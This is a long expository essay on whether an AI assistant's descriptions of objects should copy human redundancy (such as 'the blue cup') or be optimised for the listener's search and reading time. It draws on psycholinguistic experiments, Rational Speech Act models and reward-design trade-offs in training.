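The protection depends on λ, which sets how heavily the developer penalizes departures from the starting model. Suppose that model, which learned from human text, uses "blue blue" once in 10,000 times. With λ = 0.1, the phrase's higher score multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7, so it remains very rare. With λ = 0.01, the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the assistant says "blue blue" 69 per cent of the time.

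The penalty also works only against errors that favour strange language. If raters prefer "the blue cup" for no good reason, the penalty does little to stop the model overusing it, because people often say it anyway. Suppose the starting model uses the phrase 30 per cent of the time and raters prefer it three times in four, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 1.10. With λ = 1, training raises the phrase's share to 56 per cent. Padding is also ordinary human language, so the penalty does little against it either. This argument therefore supports human usage as a limit on training, and a developer can accept it while rewarding something else within that limit.

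### Whose habits, and whose limits

One objection to imitating human speakers is that people differ, as van Deemter noted. Viethen and colleagues had descriptions from several people for each picture, and where those people chose different properties, no single output could match them all. A defender can reply that a listener who doesn't know a speaker can rely only on her expectations about people in general. Kreiss and Degen predicted one group's interpretations from another group's speech, which suggests that the average way of speaking is useful even if no individual talks exactly that way.

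That reply is less convincing for an assistant that someone uses every day, because listeners also learn the habits of individual speakers. *A model of rational interlocutors* describes an experiment in which people heard two speakers, one of whom left out size words that listeners needed. When people were then shown new instructions with words such as "tall" or "skinny", they attributed them to the speaker who had used adjectives properly. An assistant that reproduces the mixture of habits in the whole population may say "the cup" now and "the blue cup" a minute later, so its user has less of a pattern to learn.

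Another objection is that human habits reflect human limits, mental as well as physical. Caren and colleagues give the example of someone imitating a jackhammer more slowly than it really sounds, because moving the tongue that fast is hard. A loudspeaker doesn't have this limit, so an assistant that copies the slower version may lose accuracy without gaining anything. The same would be true of surplus adjectives if speakers used them only to avoid the effort of checking what the listener needs.

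But listeners have learned to use some of these limits. Ryskin and colleagues mention a study in which a speaker's hesitation led people to expect the name of an unfamiliar object. The effect vanished when they heard that the speaker had a disorder that makes objects hard to recognise. A model that hesitated where people do would preserve this cue, even though it doesn't have the difficulty that makes people hesitate. This argument supports copying only the habits that listeners learn something from, and a developer who copies all of human speech would copy the other habits too.

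Finally, a reader may prefer that a machine not sound human. An assistant can leave out jokes and hesitations and still mention what a person would, such as that a carrot is purple. But the argument from listeners' expectations assumes that people interpret a machine's words as they would a person's. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) points out that the evidence that listeners fill in what a speaker leaves unsaid comes from exchanges between people. Someone who hears "the tall glass" from an assistant may look for a short one, or may suppose that the assistant always mentions height.

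## The case for rewarding what helps the listener

A developer who isn't sure how people interpret "the tall glass" can watch what they do when an assistant says it. Some researchers would judge any utterance this way. They would call it good if the listener reaches the right result with little effort, even if it is longer than necessary or unlike what most people would say. The same phrase can then be good in one situation and bad in another. For example, "the blue cup" is better than "the cup" only if the extra word saves more time than it takes.

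### Sharing the work

Older theories of reference assumed that speakers try to use the shortest phrase that lets the listener identify the right thing. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, objected that these theories treat a speaker like someone writing to a distant reader. In conversation the listener can ask, correct or interrupt, so two people can share the work of establishing what the speaker is referring to.

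Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs seated pairs of students on either side of a screen and gave each student the same 12 cards, showing abstract figures made of geometric shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers the same way. Each pair did this six times. In the first round, one director used a whole sentence to compare one figure to an ice skater with both arms out in front. By the sixth round, he called it "the ice skater". Matchers offered a detail of their own and asked the director to confirm it for 37 per cent of the figures in the first round, but for only 2 per cent in the last.

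Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that people minimise collaborative effort, which is all the work the speaker and listener do from the moment the speaker starts to refer to something until both accept that the listener has understood. A careful first phrase takes more planning but usually needs less repair. Speakers may still start with a phrase they know is inadequate, such as "what's-his-name", because they are short of time or don't know what the listener will recognise. The older theories, in which the first phrase should be sufficient, don't predict this. When the listener accepts a short phrase at once, that phrase also takes the least work for the pair.

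### Weighing information against cost

The Rational Speech Act model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, describes a speaker who weighs how much the listener learns from an utterance against the effort of saying it. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the model with a big blue pin, a big red pin and a small blue pin.

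The model starts with a literal listener, who takes words at face value and picks at random among the objects they fit. Her chance of picking object o after hearing utterance u is

P_L(o | u) = F(u, o) / (the sum of F(u, o′) over every object o′ in view),

where F is 1 if the utterance is true of the object and 0 if it isn't. A speaker who wants her to pick o gives each possible utterance a utility,

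U(u, o) = β_i × ln P_L(o | u) − β_c × c(u).

The first term is the utterance's informativeness and the second its cost, and the two β values set how much each matters. The speaker then chooses u with probability

P_S(u | o) = e^U(u, o) / (the sum of e^U(u′, o) over every possible utterance u′).

This rule, called softmax, makes utterances with higher utility more likely without ruling out the rest.

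Suppose the speaker means the small blue pin. "Small" fits only that pin, so a listener who hears it will certainly pick the right one, while a listener who hears "blue" has a one-half chance of doing so. If the speaker has only these two words and neither takes any effort to say, she says "small" two-thirds of the time when β_i is 1 and 97 per cent of the time when β_i is 5.

"Small blue" also makes the listener certain, so it is exactly as informative as "small". With any penalty for the extra word, the model favours the shorter phrase. It would favour the longer one if longer phrases were penalised less, but Degen and colleagues find that assumption implausible, so they changed F instead.

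### Words that fit by degrees

People can disagree about whether a pin counts as small, and they disagree less about whether it is blue. Degen and colleagues therefore let F take any value between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a size word has a fit of 0.8 with objects it describes and 0.2 with others, while a colour word has 0.99 and 0.01. The fit of a two-word phrase is the product of the fits of its words. For a speaker who means the small blue pin, the calculation runs as follows:

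| | "Small" | "Blue" | "Small blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the small blue pin | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.792 |
| Fit with the big blue pin | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.198 |
| Fit with the big red pin | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Total | 1.20 | 1.99 | 0.992 |
| Chance that the listener picks the small blue pin | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The "redundant" colour word raises the listener's chance of success from 67 to 80 per cent, because it almost rules out the red pin, which the listener might still have chosen after hearing only "small". Degen and colleagues report a much smaller gain for the same settings, from 0.48 to 0.50. Those figures match a listener who takes the exponential of each fit before dividing by the total, a step missing from their formula.

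A redundant size word adds much less. If the speaker means the big red pin, "red" already gives the listener a 98.0 per cent chance of picking it, and "big red" raises that only to 98.8. When the speaker chooses between the shorter and longer phrases, with the weight β_i set to 22 and a penalty of 2.7 for the extra word, she says "small blue" 78 per cent of the time and "big red" 7 per cent. In an experiment that Degen and colleagues cite, people added an unnecessary colour 79 per cent of the time and an unnecessary size 7 per cent. I chose the weight and the penalty to produce this match, so it doesn't test the model, but it shows that a speaker who cares about being understood could add redundant colours far more often than redundant sizes.

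The model also predicts that the usefulness of a colour word depends on the surrounding objects. If two more big red pins join the display, "small" gives the listener only a 50 per cent chance of picking the right pin, while "small blue" still gives her an 80 per cent chance. If every pin is blue, the colour word adds nothing. People's descriptions of furniture show a similar pattern. In two experiments by Koolen and colleagues, speakers mentioned colour needlessly more often when the pieces varied more. The rate rose from 4 to 24 per cent in one experiment and from 9 to 18 per cent in the other.

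Treating fit as a matter of degree can also explain why speakers mention a purple carrot's colour. If "carrot" fits a purple carrot less well than an orange one, adding "purple" makes up some of the difference.

Degen and colleagues chose the values 0.8 and 0.99 because they came closest to reproducing how often speakers add words, so these chances are not measurements of real listeners. Someone who sees one small pin and two big ones is unlikely to pick the wrong one a third of the time when asked for the small one. The model shows that redundancy would be rational if listeners were this uncertain, but experiments on listeners are needed to find out whether they are.

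### Counting the time it takes to look

The literal listener picks an object after hearing the whole phrase, and the model does not include how long she takes to pick it. On the table with forty pieces of crockery and one cup, she might always find the cup, but she would still have to look for it.

*The social basis of referential communication* (Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernández, 2022) presents a model built around this search, called Incremental Collaborative Efficiency. The model simulates a listener who starts looking as soon as she hears the first useful word, and it favours expressions that shorten her search. Its main assumption about eyesight, described in the earlier *A computational model of reference production based on listener visual-search costs* (Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez, 2021), is that people can detect colour at the edge of their vision but have to look straight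 at an object to judge its material or kind. "The red cup" and "the plastic cup" may identify the same cup equally well, but the first should lead the listener to it sooner.

In a simplified version of the search, a listener who checks N objects one at a time in random order needs (N + 1) / 2 glances on average to find the right one. If a colour word lets her ignore everything except the k objects of that colour, she needs (k + 1) / 2. If she is looking for a blue cup among forty pieces of crockery, sixteen of them blue, the word "blue" cuts the average from 20.5 glances to 8.5. It cuts the average to one if only the cup is blue, and makes no difference if everything is. Research on visual search supports the general pattern. *Search Efficiency Drives Reference Production Across Modalities, But Colour Is Special* (Giles, Rubio-Fernandez and Mollica, 2026) describes a display of nine items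 in which knowing the target's colour roughly halves the search if half the items share it, and makes no difference if all of them do.

Word order also matters. An English listener hears "blue" before "cup" and can use it from the start. In Spanish the colour usually comes after the noun, and by then the listener may already have found the cup. The model therefore predicts that English speakers will add redundant colours more often than Spanish speakers, and they do. A rule that only counts words would not predict this difference, since the colour adds one word in both languages.

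To test the model, Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez first confirmed with an eye-tracking task that colour catches the eye more than material does. They also found that descriptions people rated more highly helped listeners find the objects faster, with a correlation of −0.88 between rating and search time. The model then reproduced three known habits of speakers, who use more redundant colour words in crowded scenes, fewer when more of the objects share the target's colour, and more in English than in Spanish.

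The most direct comparison between the search model and brevity came from a task in which people rated how natural descriptions by colour and material sounded. The ratings correlated at 0.93 with the search model's predictions and at 0.70 with those of a model that penalised length. Squared, these correlations mean that the search model accounts for about 86 per cent of the variation in the ratings and the brevity model for about 49 per cent.

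This is strong evidence that brevity alone is a poor account of what people find natural to say. It doesn't show whether the search model or the model with graded fits is better, because both favour colour words in varied scenes. People also don't follow the listener's needs exactly. Giles and colleagues found that speakers mention colour more than material even when materials are as easy to tell apart as colours. Training an assistant on search times wouldn't reward that preference unless it helped listeners.

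### When writing costs almost nothing

The models so far leave open whose effort the cost term measures. Degen and colleagues let it depend on an utterance's length or on how common its words are. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) combines the effort of producing a message and the effort of processing it into a single number. In *A model of rational interlocutors*, the speaker minimises the cost of being misunderstood plus a "production cost" that is higher for wording that is rare or unsuitable for the partner.

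A single number may be enough for two people who both have to work at a conversation. But an assistant can write another ten words with almost no effort, while the person reading them still has to spend time on each one. Suppose an extra word takes w seconds to write and r seconds to read, and saves the reader s seconds of searching. If we count both people's time equally, a human writer should include the word when

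s > w + r.

For an assistant, w is close to zero, so the condition becomes s > r. The assistant should therefore include some words that a considerate person would leave out.

The assistant should also leave out some words that a person would include, because a shorter message can take more work to plan. To be sure that one detail is enough to identify an object, a speaker has to check that nothing else in view shares it. Adding several details may be easier.

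The following calculation illustrates both cases with invented figures. Writing a word takes a person one second, and reading a word or taking a glance takes a quarter of a second. The first scene is the table with forty pieces of crockery, sixteen of them blue, and a single cup next to a conspicuous teapot. The second has twelve cups with intricate patterns, and only one has a line that forks. A person needs 15 seconds to confirm that only one does, while the assistant can check its list of the patterns at once. All times are in seconds.

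| Scene | Message | Planning and writing, for a person | Reading | Searching | Total if a person writes | Total if an assistant writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crockery | "The cup" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| Crockery | "The blue cup" | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Crockery | "The blue cup by the teapot" | 6.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Patterned cups | "The cup with the wavy line that goes right round it and forks near the handle" | 16.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 6.0 |
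| Patterned cups | "The cup with the forked line" | 21.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 3.5 |

On the crowded table, the best message from a person is "the blue cup". Adding "by the teapot" would save the reader 1.6 seconds of searching, but it would take her 0.75 seconds to read and the writer three seconds to write. The assistant should add it, because its own writing time doesn't count. With the patterned cups, a person should write the long description rather than spend 15 seconds checking whether a shorter one would do, but the assistant should do the check and send the shorter one.

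The second result depends on the assistant being able to check quickly. If the reader has to wait more than 2.5 seconds for the check, the long description is better. A human writer can be in much the same position as the assistant. Someone who writes a sign for thousands of visitors should spend a long time on the wording, since any time it saves is saved for every visitor who reads it.

Misunderstandings strengthen the case for the occasional extra word. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's matchers could interrupt as soon as something was unclear, but someone who reads a finished answer has to write a question and wait. At one second per word, a six-word question takes her six seconds to write. A word that takes a quarter of a second to read is worth including if it lowers the chance of such a question by more than about four percentage points, even if it doesn't speed up her search. Formal models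 are less help here. *Collaborative Rational Speech Act* (2025) notes that existing versions of the Rational Speech Act model don't work well for conversations in which people's beliefs change from one turn to the next.

### Short text can be slow to read

The calculation above wrongly assumes that every word takes equally long to read. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared texts by people with versions that language models had rewritten. The rewrites were shorter and took slightly less time to read in total, but more time per word, and the increase per word tended to be larger when the language model had cut more. These reading times were predictions from a model trained on records of eye movements, not measurements of people reading the texts. If they are right, cutting a tenth of the words saves less than a tenth of the reading time.

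Some of what assistants write is dense in ways that people usually avoid. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted features that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty. One is a noun used as a verb, as in "calendar it". Another is a verb that normally needs a living subject but is given a nonliving one, as when a function in a program "swallows" something. All nine recent models they tested used such verbs, and rare word sequences, more than comparable human writing did. They also translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but makes unusual wording more common. This made most of the difficult features less frequent, so the models could have written much the same thing more plainly.

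Clark and colleagues suggest that training is responsible. Human language has to be reasonably easy both to produce and to understand, and a model that learns from human text inherits this balance. Later training often rewards correct answers in mathematics and programming, whether or not a person could follow the text. Compressed phrases then become an advantage, because models can fit only a limited amount of text into their working context. This suggests that writing is not always almost effortless for an assistant. If a developer penalizes it for every token, it may use fewer tokens even when that makes the text harder to understand. Clark and colleagues found support for this when they trained a model with a length penalty. The problem may not be permanent, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of features that make text difficult to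 read.

### Results that are expensive or misleading

The main objection to rewarding what helps the listener is that someone has to observe whether it helped. A rater can compare two phrases in a few seconds, and a program can count words at almost no cost. But to find out which phrase works better, a developer needs people to try acting on them. For advice on a career or an illness, the result may take months to appear.

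A developer may also measure the wrong result. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that listeners usually show they have understood by carrying on with the conversation. But a listener may also carry on because she hasn't noticed that she has misunderstood, or because she would rather not admit that she is lost. An assistant rewarded whenever the user asked no further questions would earn the reward in both cases.

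A reward that ignores the time and effort a person needs to read and use a text can make the text too long or too compressed. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, models trained only on whether a simulated listener found the target raised human listeners' success to as much as 86 per cent, but their average description grew from 15.4 words to as many as 24.4. Rewarding correct answers in mathematics, also without counting the reader's time, seems to have made text too compressed, if Clark and colleagues are right.

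Defenders of listener-based rewards reply that this is a reason to measure effort as well as success. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) reports that rewarding models only for reducing effort produced shorter messages that communicated less well, while also rewarding success made the models both more successful and more efficient with people. Eye movements offer a more detailed measure. One reward in the gaze study credits only the words up to the listener's first look at the target, plus the decision to stop.

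They can also reply that a developer doesn't need to hire a listener for every training example. The simulated listener in the gaze study learned from 16,982 recordings of people's eye movements, covering 1,799 descriptions. The researchers could then use it to train a speaker on about 38,000 other images. A rater's approval, like a simulated listener's response, is only a stand-in for the result.

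The reply about expense is persuasive for simple tasks such as finding a cup, but weaker for tasks whose results take months. There are few recordings of such tasks from which to build a simulated listener, and the developer must still decide which result matters and how long to wait for it. Simulation can also bring back the problem of measuring the wrong thing. Every recording in the gaze study came from a person who had found the right object, so the simulated listener never learned what a confused person does. It may therefore have found targets from descriptions that would have left some people guessing. To avoid this, a developer would need recordings of people who looked in the wrong place.

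## Whether human redundancy helps listeners or spares speakers

There are many examples of what people say but few recordings of confused listeners. If speakers choose their extra words to help listeners, a model that imitates them will learn to help too, without anyone having to time how long listeners take to find an object. But a speaker may say "the blue cup" only because adding a word is easier than checking the table for a second cup. A model that imitates her then learns a shortcut it doesn't need.

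It is hard to tell from speech alone whether redundant words help the listener or spare the speaker effort. Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?*, considers it "pretty much futile" to ask which of the two a colour word serves when both can see the same objects, since whatever stands out to one will usually stand out to the other. Researchers can still study when speakers add redundant words and measure how long listeners take to act on them.

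### When people mention colour

Rubio-Fernández had 78 students dress paper dolls. Each student saw a picture of a doll wearing three garments and told the experimenter which ones to click on. Every screen showed four different garments, so "the dress" was always enough. Half of the students spoke English and half Spanish. Some saw garments in four different colours, and others saw four garments of the same colour. They named the colour this often:

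| | Four colours | One colour |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 95% | 37% |
| Spanish speakers | 59% | 5% |

Both differences are in the direction that would help a listener, as the search model in the previous section predicts. A colour word is less useful among things of the same colour, and when it comes after the noun, as in "el vestido azul".

*Overspecification and incremental referential processing* (Fukumura and Carminati, 2021) offers an explanation for the gap between the languages that doesn't depend on concern for the listener. A Spanish speaker has to plan the noun first, so she attends early to the kinds of object present and is more likely to notice before speaking that the noun is enough. The paper cites an experiment in which Spanish-English bilinguals looked sooner at an object of contrasting size when speaking English, where the size word comes first. This explanation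 fits large displays better than small ones, though, because anyone can see at a glance that four garments are all different.

The 37 per cent is harder to explain as help, since naming the colour can't speed up a search among four blue garments. In a study with the same procedure, English speakers never named the colour of geometrical figures when all the figures shared it. Rubio-Fernández suggests that people mention the colour of clothes because colour matters so much to clothes. But it presumably matters as much in Spain, where speakers hardly ever mentioned it.

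Her second experiment tested more directly whether speakers add colour words for the listener's sake. She asked 29 Spanish speakers to name one object in a grid of 12, all of different kinds. Some objects had their usual colour, like a yellow lemon. Some, like a cup, could be any colour, and others had an impossible colour, like a pink banana or a blue camel. She told about half of the participants, falsely, that people in an earlier round had overlooked a second object of the same kind, so the experimenter had to ask which one they meant.

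The warning raised the share of descriptions that named an impossible colour from 14 to 67 per cent. For objects that come in many colours, the share naming the colour rose from 6 to 16 per cent, not a statistically significant change, and nobody in either group named a usual colour. People added the colour mainly where a listener would otherwise have looked for the wrong one, such as yellow when the banana was pink. If the warning had simply made them wordier, they should have named more colours of every sort. But the groups were small, and speakers are most likely to notice the colour of something like a pink banana, so a general urge to say more might show up there first.

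Rubio-Fernández also argues that a truly selfish speaker who didn't want to check for a second cup would just say "the cup", not "the blue cup", and leave the listener to ask which one she meant. The colour word is then a precaution on the listener's behalf, even if it saves the speaker some looking. This is a good reason to doubt that speakers add surplus words merely out of laziness. But an assistant with a complete list of what is on the table doesn't need the precaution.

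### Falling bats and an imaginary co-worker

Colour is easy to see and name, so a speaker who simply mentions whatever she notices will often seem considerate of the listener. Giles and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by controlling how hard each property was to perceive, and by using sound as well as sight.

The participants played quality inspectors at a baseball bat factory. Three bats fell down the screen one after another, and each landed with the sound of wood or metal. When all three had disappeared, an X marked where the defective one had been, and the participant typed a description of it for Ralph, an imaginary co-worker. According to the instructions, Ralph was equally good at finding bats by colour and by material. In some rounds colour alone identified the bat and material was redundant, and in others it was the other way round.

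Giles and colleagues calibrated the examples for each person, because a shade that one person can't place between yellow and orange may look plainly orange to another. They made sounds that changed from one material to another in 10 steps, and colours that changed from blue to green or from yellow to orange in 50 steps. Participants labelled one example after another. Consistent answers moved them further along the series, and an inconsistent answer moved them back. Each person's hard example came from the point where their labels kept switching, and their easy example came from near the end of the series. Of 120 recruits, 43 did not produce a usable set of examples. The researchers excluded five more who often failed to identify the bat, which left 72.

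If speakers want to shorten a search, they should add the redundant property mainly when it is easy to perceive and the sufficient one is hard. The regression estimated the logarithm of the odds that a participant would add it as

The value is −2.50, minus 0.94 if both properties were easy, minus 1.09 if the sufficient one was easy and the redundant one hard, and minus 1.43 if the redundant property was material rather than colour.

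The 95 per cent intervals for the three reductions were 0.68 to 1.20, 0.83 to 1.35 and 1.20 to 1.65, so none of them is likely to be zero. For a participant of average inclination, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Sufficient property | Redundant property | If colour is redundant | If material is redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to perceive | Easy | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| Easy | Easy | 3.1% | 0.8% |
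| Easy | Hard to perceive | 2.7% | 0.7% |

The probabilities are low, perhaps partly because a cartoon figure shrugged at participants who added needless words in some of the practice-like filler rounds. But they follow the predicted pattern. Speakers who just named whatever was easy to perceive would have added the redundant property as often in the second row as in the first.

Speakers may also have added the extra word for their own benefit. They found the hard shades difficult too, and participants mislabelled hard shades or sounds in 325 rounds. Someone who isn't sure whether a bat is yellow or orange may add "metal" in case she has the colour wrong. Ralph would benefit under either explanation, but he was fictional, so the experiment could not measure whether the extra word helped anyone find a bat.

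Even with the calibration, people still preferred to mention colour over material. They may trust sight more than hearing, or the cause may be salience, meaning that a contrasting colour can catch the eye before anyone looks straight at it. Giles and colleagues tested salience in a second experiment with 97 participants, of whom 60 built their descriptions by clicking buttons and 37 typed them.

This time everything was visible. The target was the only shape of its kind on the screen, so "the circle" was enough. Some participants saw shapes in a blue and a green too similar for either to stand out. Others saw shapes with vertical or horizontal stripes, and the direction of a stripe does stand out. The buttons made "green" and "vertical striped" equally easy to add. A third group saw the same two colours with the rarer names "teal" and "jade", to check whether people add colour words only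 because the words are common.

Participants still preferred to add colour. The odds of adding the direction of the stripes were about 38 per cent of the odds of adding "blue" or "green" (a coefficient of −0.97, with an interval from −1.20 to −0.75). The rare colour names made little difference (−0.20, from −0.44 to 0.03), and the people who typed showed the same preference. Neither the number of shapes (3 to 16) nor the number that shared the target's colour had a notable effect, although the study was too small to measure these effects precisely.

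Therefore, neither salience nor the effort of writing can fully explain the preference for colour. Giles and colleagues suggest that speakers have learned from experience that colour usually works, and keep using it even where it does little. If they are right, the habit began because it helped listeners, but speakers now follow it whatever the scene. An AI assistant that imitated people would learn to overuse colour too.

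### Shortcuts, copying and routine

Some causes of redundancy have even less to do with the listener. In *Modeling Overspecification as Uncertainty About Feature Uniqueness*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg propose that a speaker who hasn't looked at everything in view allows for objects she may have missed. These "mirage competitors" share some of the target's features but not all. A speaker who describes a monster by its ears can't rule out another monster in the scene with the same ears, so she also mentions its tail. This is sensible if checking would take longer than saying the extra word.

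Mayn and colleagues asked 89 people to describe one of three monsters. People included more redundant features when the monsters differed in their ears, mouths and tails than when they differed in only one of these. The model predicts this, but so does the model with graded fits from the previous section. A better test would make a scene easier to check without changing its objects. The researchers piloted such a test by sorting the objects, and redundancy fell slightly but not significantly. Their explanation is plausible, but there is still little evidence for it.

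In the same experiment, some participants typed on their own keyboard and others used an on-screen keyboard with scrambled letters. Those using the scrambled keyboard left out more of the redundant features, although nothing had changed for the reader. A developer who collects descriptions will therefore get more or fewer redundant words depending on how people type the descriptions.

People also copy each other's redundancy. In *A model of rational interlocutors*, people used more surplus words with partners who did the same. Loy and Smith (2021) studied this over longer exchanges in *Speakers Align With Their Partner's Overspecification During Interaction*. Participants took turns with a partner describing one of two pictures, which differed in both kind and colour, so "the sock" was always enough. They thought the partner was a real person, but were hearing recordings. In an online experiment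 with 87 people, those whose partner always named the colour did so about 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent when the partner never did. Size words, which people seldom add needlessly, went from under a fifth of descriptions to about two-thirds.

In a further experiment, the partner always named colours at first, then stopped halfway through for some participants. In the second half, those participants named the colour about 44 per cent of the time, compared with about 82 per cent for participants whose partner kept naming colours. Participants therefore followed their partner's change even after settling into a routine.

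With only two pictures, the colour could hardly have saved the partner much searching. Loy and Smith leave open whether people copied automatically or because they assumed that the partner found colour words useful. If copying was automatic, people should have copied more when the same colour came up again, but Loy and Smith found little sign of that. If it was deliberate, people meant to be considerate, but a developer still couldn't conclude that the colour word helped the partner.

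Speakers also reuse their earlier phrasing. Tarenskeen, Broersma and Geurts (2015), in *Overspecification of color, pattern, and size*, found that people who described objects by colour in some rounds and by pattern in others added the two redundantly about equally often. When each person dealt with only one property, they added pattern as rarely as size. People who had got used to saying "the yellow cup" apparently went on to say "the striped cup".

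The same inertia may explain a puzzling result about colour. Rubio-Fernández notes that in an earlier study by Belke and Meyer, people named the colour of figures in up to 66.5 per cent of displays where all the figures were the same colour. Those displays were mixed in with many-coloured ones, where naming the colour had some use. In her own study, people saw only one-colour displays of figures and never named the colour.

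### What the extra word does to listeners

The best-known evidence that surplus words do harm comes from Paul Engelhardt and colleagues. In a 2006 experiment with Bailey and Ferreira, listeners had difficulty with overinformative descriptions. In a 2011 experiment with Demiral and Ferreira, which Rubio-Fernández describes, people saw two figures and pressed a button to show which side held, for example, "the red square". They responded more slowly when the other figure was a blue circle, which made "red" unnecessary, than when it was a blue square. The unnecessary adjective also produced an N400, a change in the brain's electrical activity that the researchers took as a sign that a word was unexpected or hard to fit into its context.

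Rubio-Fernández objects that a colour word cannot help listeners when a display has only two figures, because there is nothing to search for. She adds that speakers rarely name the colour in such displays, and that listeners may have been reacting to an unnatural phrase. The second point is weaker, because Loy and Smith's participants also had only two pictures in front of them, and most began by naming the colour.

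A more basic limitation is that the experiment didn't test whether "the red square" slows listeners down compared with "the square", which is what a developer choosing between the phrases wants to know. Listeners heard "the red square" in both conditions and needed the adjective in only one.

Fukumura and Carminati make the same complaint about evidence that redundancy helps listeners. In Tourtouri, Delogu and colleagues (2019), *Rational over-specification in visually-situated comprehension and production*, people who heard "find the blue ball" looked at the right ball more when it was the only ball than when there were two. But the word "ball" was enough to identify it only when there was one ball, so the noun could have produced the whole effect.

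Tourtouri and colleagues' other finding is easier to interpret. "Blue" helped when few of the objects were blue, but not when many were. They measure a listener's uncertainty as entropy, which is log₂ N bits for N equally likely objects. On the small table with six things, a listener starts with 2.58 bits. "Blue" narrows the choice to the cup and the bowl, which leaves 1 bit, so the word removes 1.58 bits. If five of the six things were blue, it would remove only 0.26 bits.

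Fukumura and Carminati compared longer descriptions with shorter ones directly. People saw four bows in different colours and patterns and clicked on the one they heard described. The first adjective was always enough to identify it. Some participants heard the description while looking at the bows, and others heard all of it before the bows appeared. The average times until they clicked were, in milliseconds:

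| Description | Heard while looking | Heard before looking |
|---|---|---|
| "The spotty bow" | 2,019 | 1,502 |
| "The spotty green bow" | 2,211 | 1,196 |
| "The green bow" | 1,619 | 1,041 |
| "The green spotty bow" | 2,020 | 1,079 |

The extra adjective helped in only one of the four comparisons, when people heard "green" as well as "spotty" before they began to look. They could then start with the colour, which was easier to see. People who were already looking had begun with "spotty", so "green" came too late to help. If no other bow was green, the word did draw their eyes more firmly to the right bow, but they waited for the end of the phrase before clicking. Much of the delay after "green spotty" was probably waiting too, since the extra word added only 38 milliseconds when people had heard it in advance.

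Even the one favourable comparison leaves out the time spent hearing "green", because the clock started when the bows appeared. In the recordings for Fukumura and Carminati's first experiment, a colour word in that position lasted about 730 milliseconds, more than twice the 306 it saved here. A listener waiting to act would have been better off without it. Someone who hears the instruction on her way to the shop loses nothing by hearing one more word, and Fukumura and Carminati suggest that speakers could say more in such cases but be brief when giving directions to a driver.

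The order of the words can matter as much as their number. In the first experiment, when the first adjective was enough to identify the object, listeners who were already looking took an average of 1,767 milliseconds to act on descriptions like "the green spotty bow" and 2,198 milliseconds on ones like "the spotty green bow". An assistant that has to mention both colour and pattern could save the listener about 0.4 seconds by putting the colour first.

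All four objects in these experiments were bows, so the noun alone was never enough to identify one, and the experiments did not compare phrases like "the blue cup" and "the cup". Fukumura and Carminati expect a colour word to bring no gain when the noun is enough and the object is easy to find. But Rubio-Fernández reports an eye-tracking study that did compare the two kinds of phrase, and people found the object sooner with the colour word in every type of display she used.

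Rehrig, Cullimore and colleagues (2021), in *When more is more*, took the question to photographs of cluttered kitchens and offices. One of them, Fernanda Ferreira, was also a co-author of the two experiments with Engelhardt that found a cost. In the first experiment 48 people read an instruction, pressed a button to see the photograph, and pressed another when they had found the object. "Scanning" in the table is the time from their first eye movement to their first look at the object, and "total" is the time from the photograph's appearance to the button press, both in milliseconds:

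| Instruction | Scanning | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "Find the lamp" | 928 | 1,910 |
| "Find the black lamp" | 779 | 1,790 |
| "Find the lamp on the upper left" | 402 | 1,265 |

Adding the colour or the location reliably shortened the scanning, but only the location reliably shortened the total. In a second experiment with 48 other people, the location was a landmark, as in "on the shelf", and neither the landmark nor the colour made a reliable difference. When the researchers pooled the results for the 22 photographs used in both experiments, colour shortened the scanning, but again not the total.

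The colour instructions worked only in the first experiment, even though they were of the same kind in both. Rehrig and colleagues suggest that the new photographs may have contained more objects of the target's colour, or that people read less carefully. In the first experiment, a third of the instructions specified which corner to look in, so it was worth reading every word. In the second, people may have picked out the noun and skipped the rest. If so, how much a detail helps depends partly on whether the reader has learned to expect useful details.

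These measurements also leave out reading time, because people read the instruction before the photograph appeared. At a quarter of a second per word, the figure assumed in the previous section, "black" would take 250 milliseconds to read and save 149 milliseconds of scanning. "On the upper left" would take a full second to read and save 645 milliseconds in total. Neither would save time overall in scenes where people find the object within two seconds anyway. In a scene that took ten seconds to search, the corner would be well worth mentioning.

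### Which surplus words are worth copying

Much of the disagreement comes from the situations that researchers chose. An extra word can save a listener almost no effort when there are only two figures on a screen, because the right one is already easy to find. It can save her more in a crowded scene. Speakers add more colour words in crowded scenes, and in the research that Giles and colleagues review, the increase is steepest when the target is the only thing of its colour. They found no such increase in their own second experiment, but they used two shades so similar that neither would have helped a listener much in finding the target.

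The evidence supports a rough division:

| Extra detail | Likely to help | Unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| A colour, before the noun | Many objects in view, few of them that colour | Two or three objects, or all the same colour |
| A surprising colour | The listener would look for the usual one | She already knows what it looks like |
| A pattern or material | The property already mentioned is hard to make out | A clear colour has already identified the object |
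| A location | It rules out most of a large scene | The landmark is itself hard to find |

The entries about surprising colours and hard-to-see properties are the least secure, because they rest mainly on what speakers do. The others have at least some support from listeners' response times. In all of them, the case for the extra word is stronger when the listener hears or reads it with time to spare.

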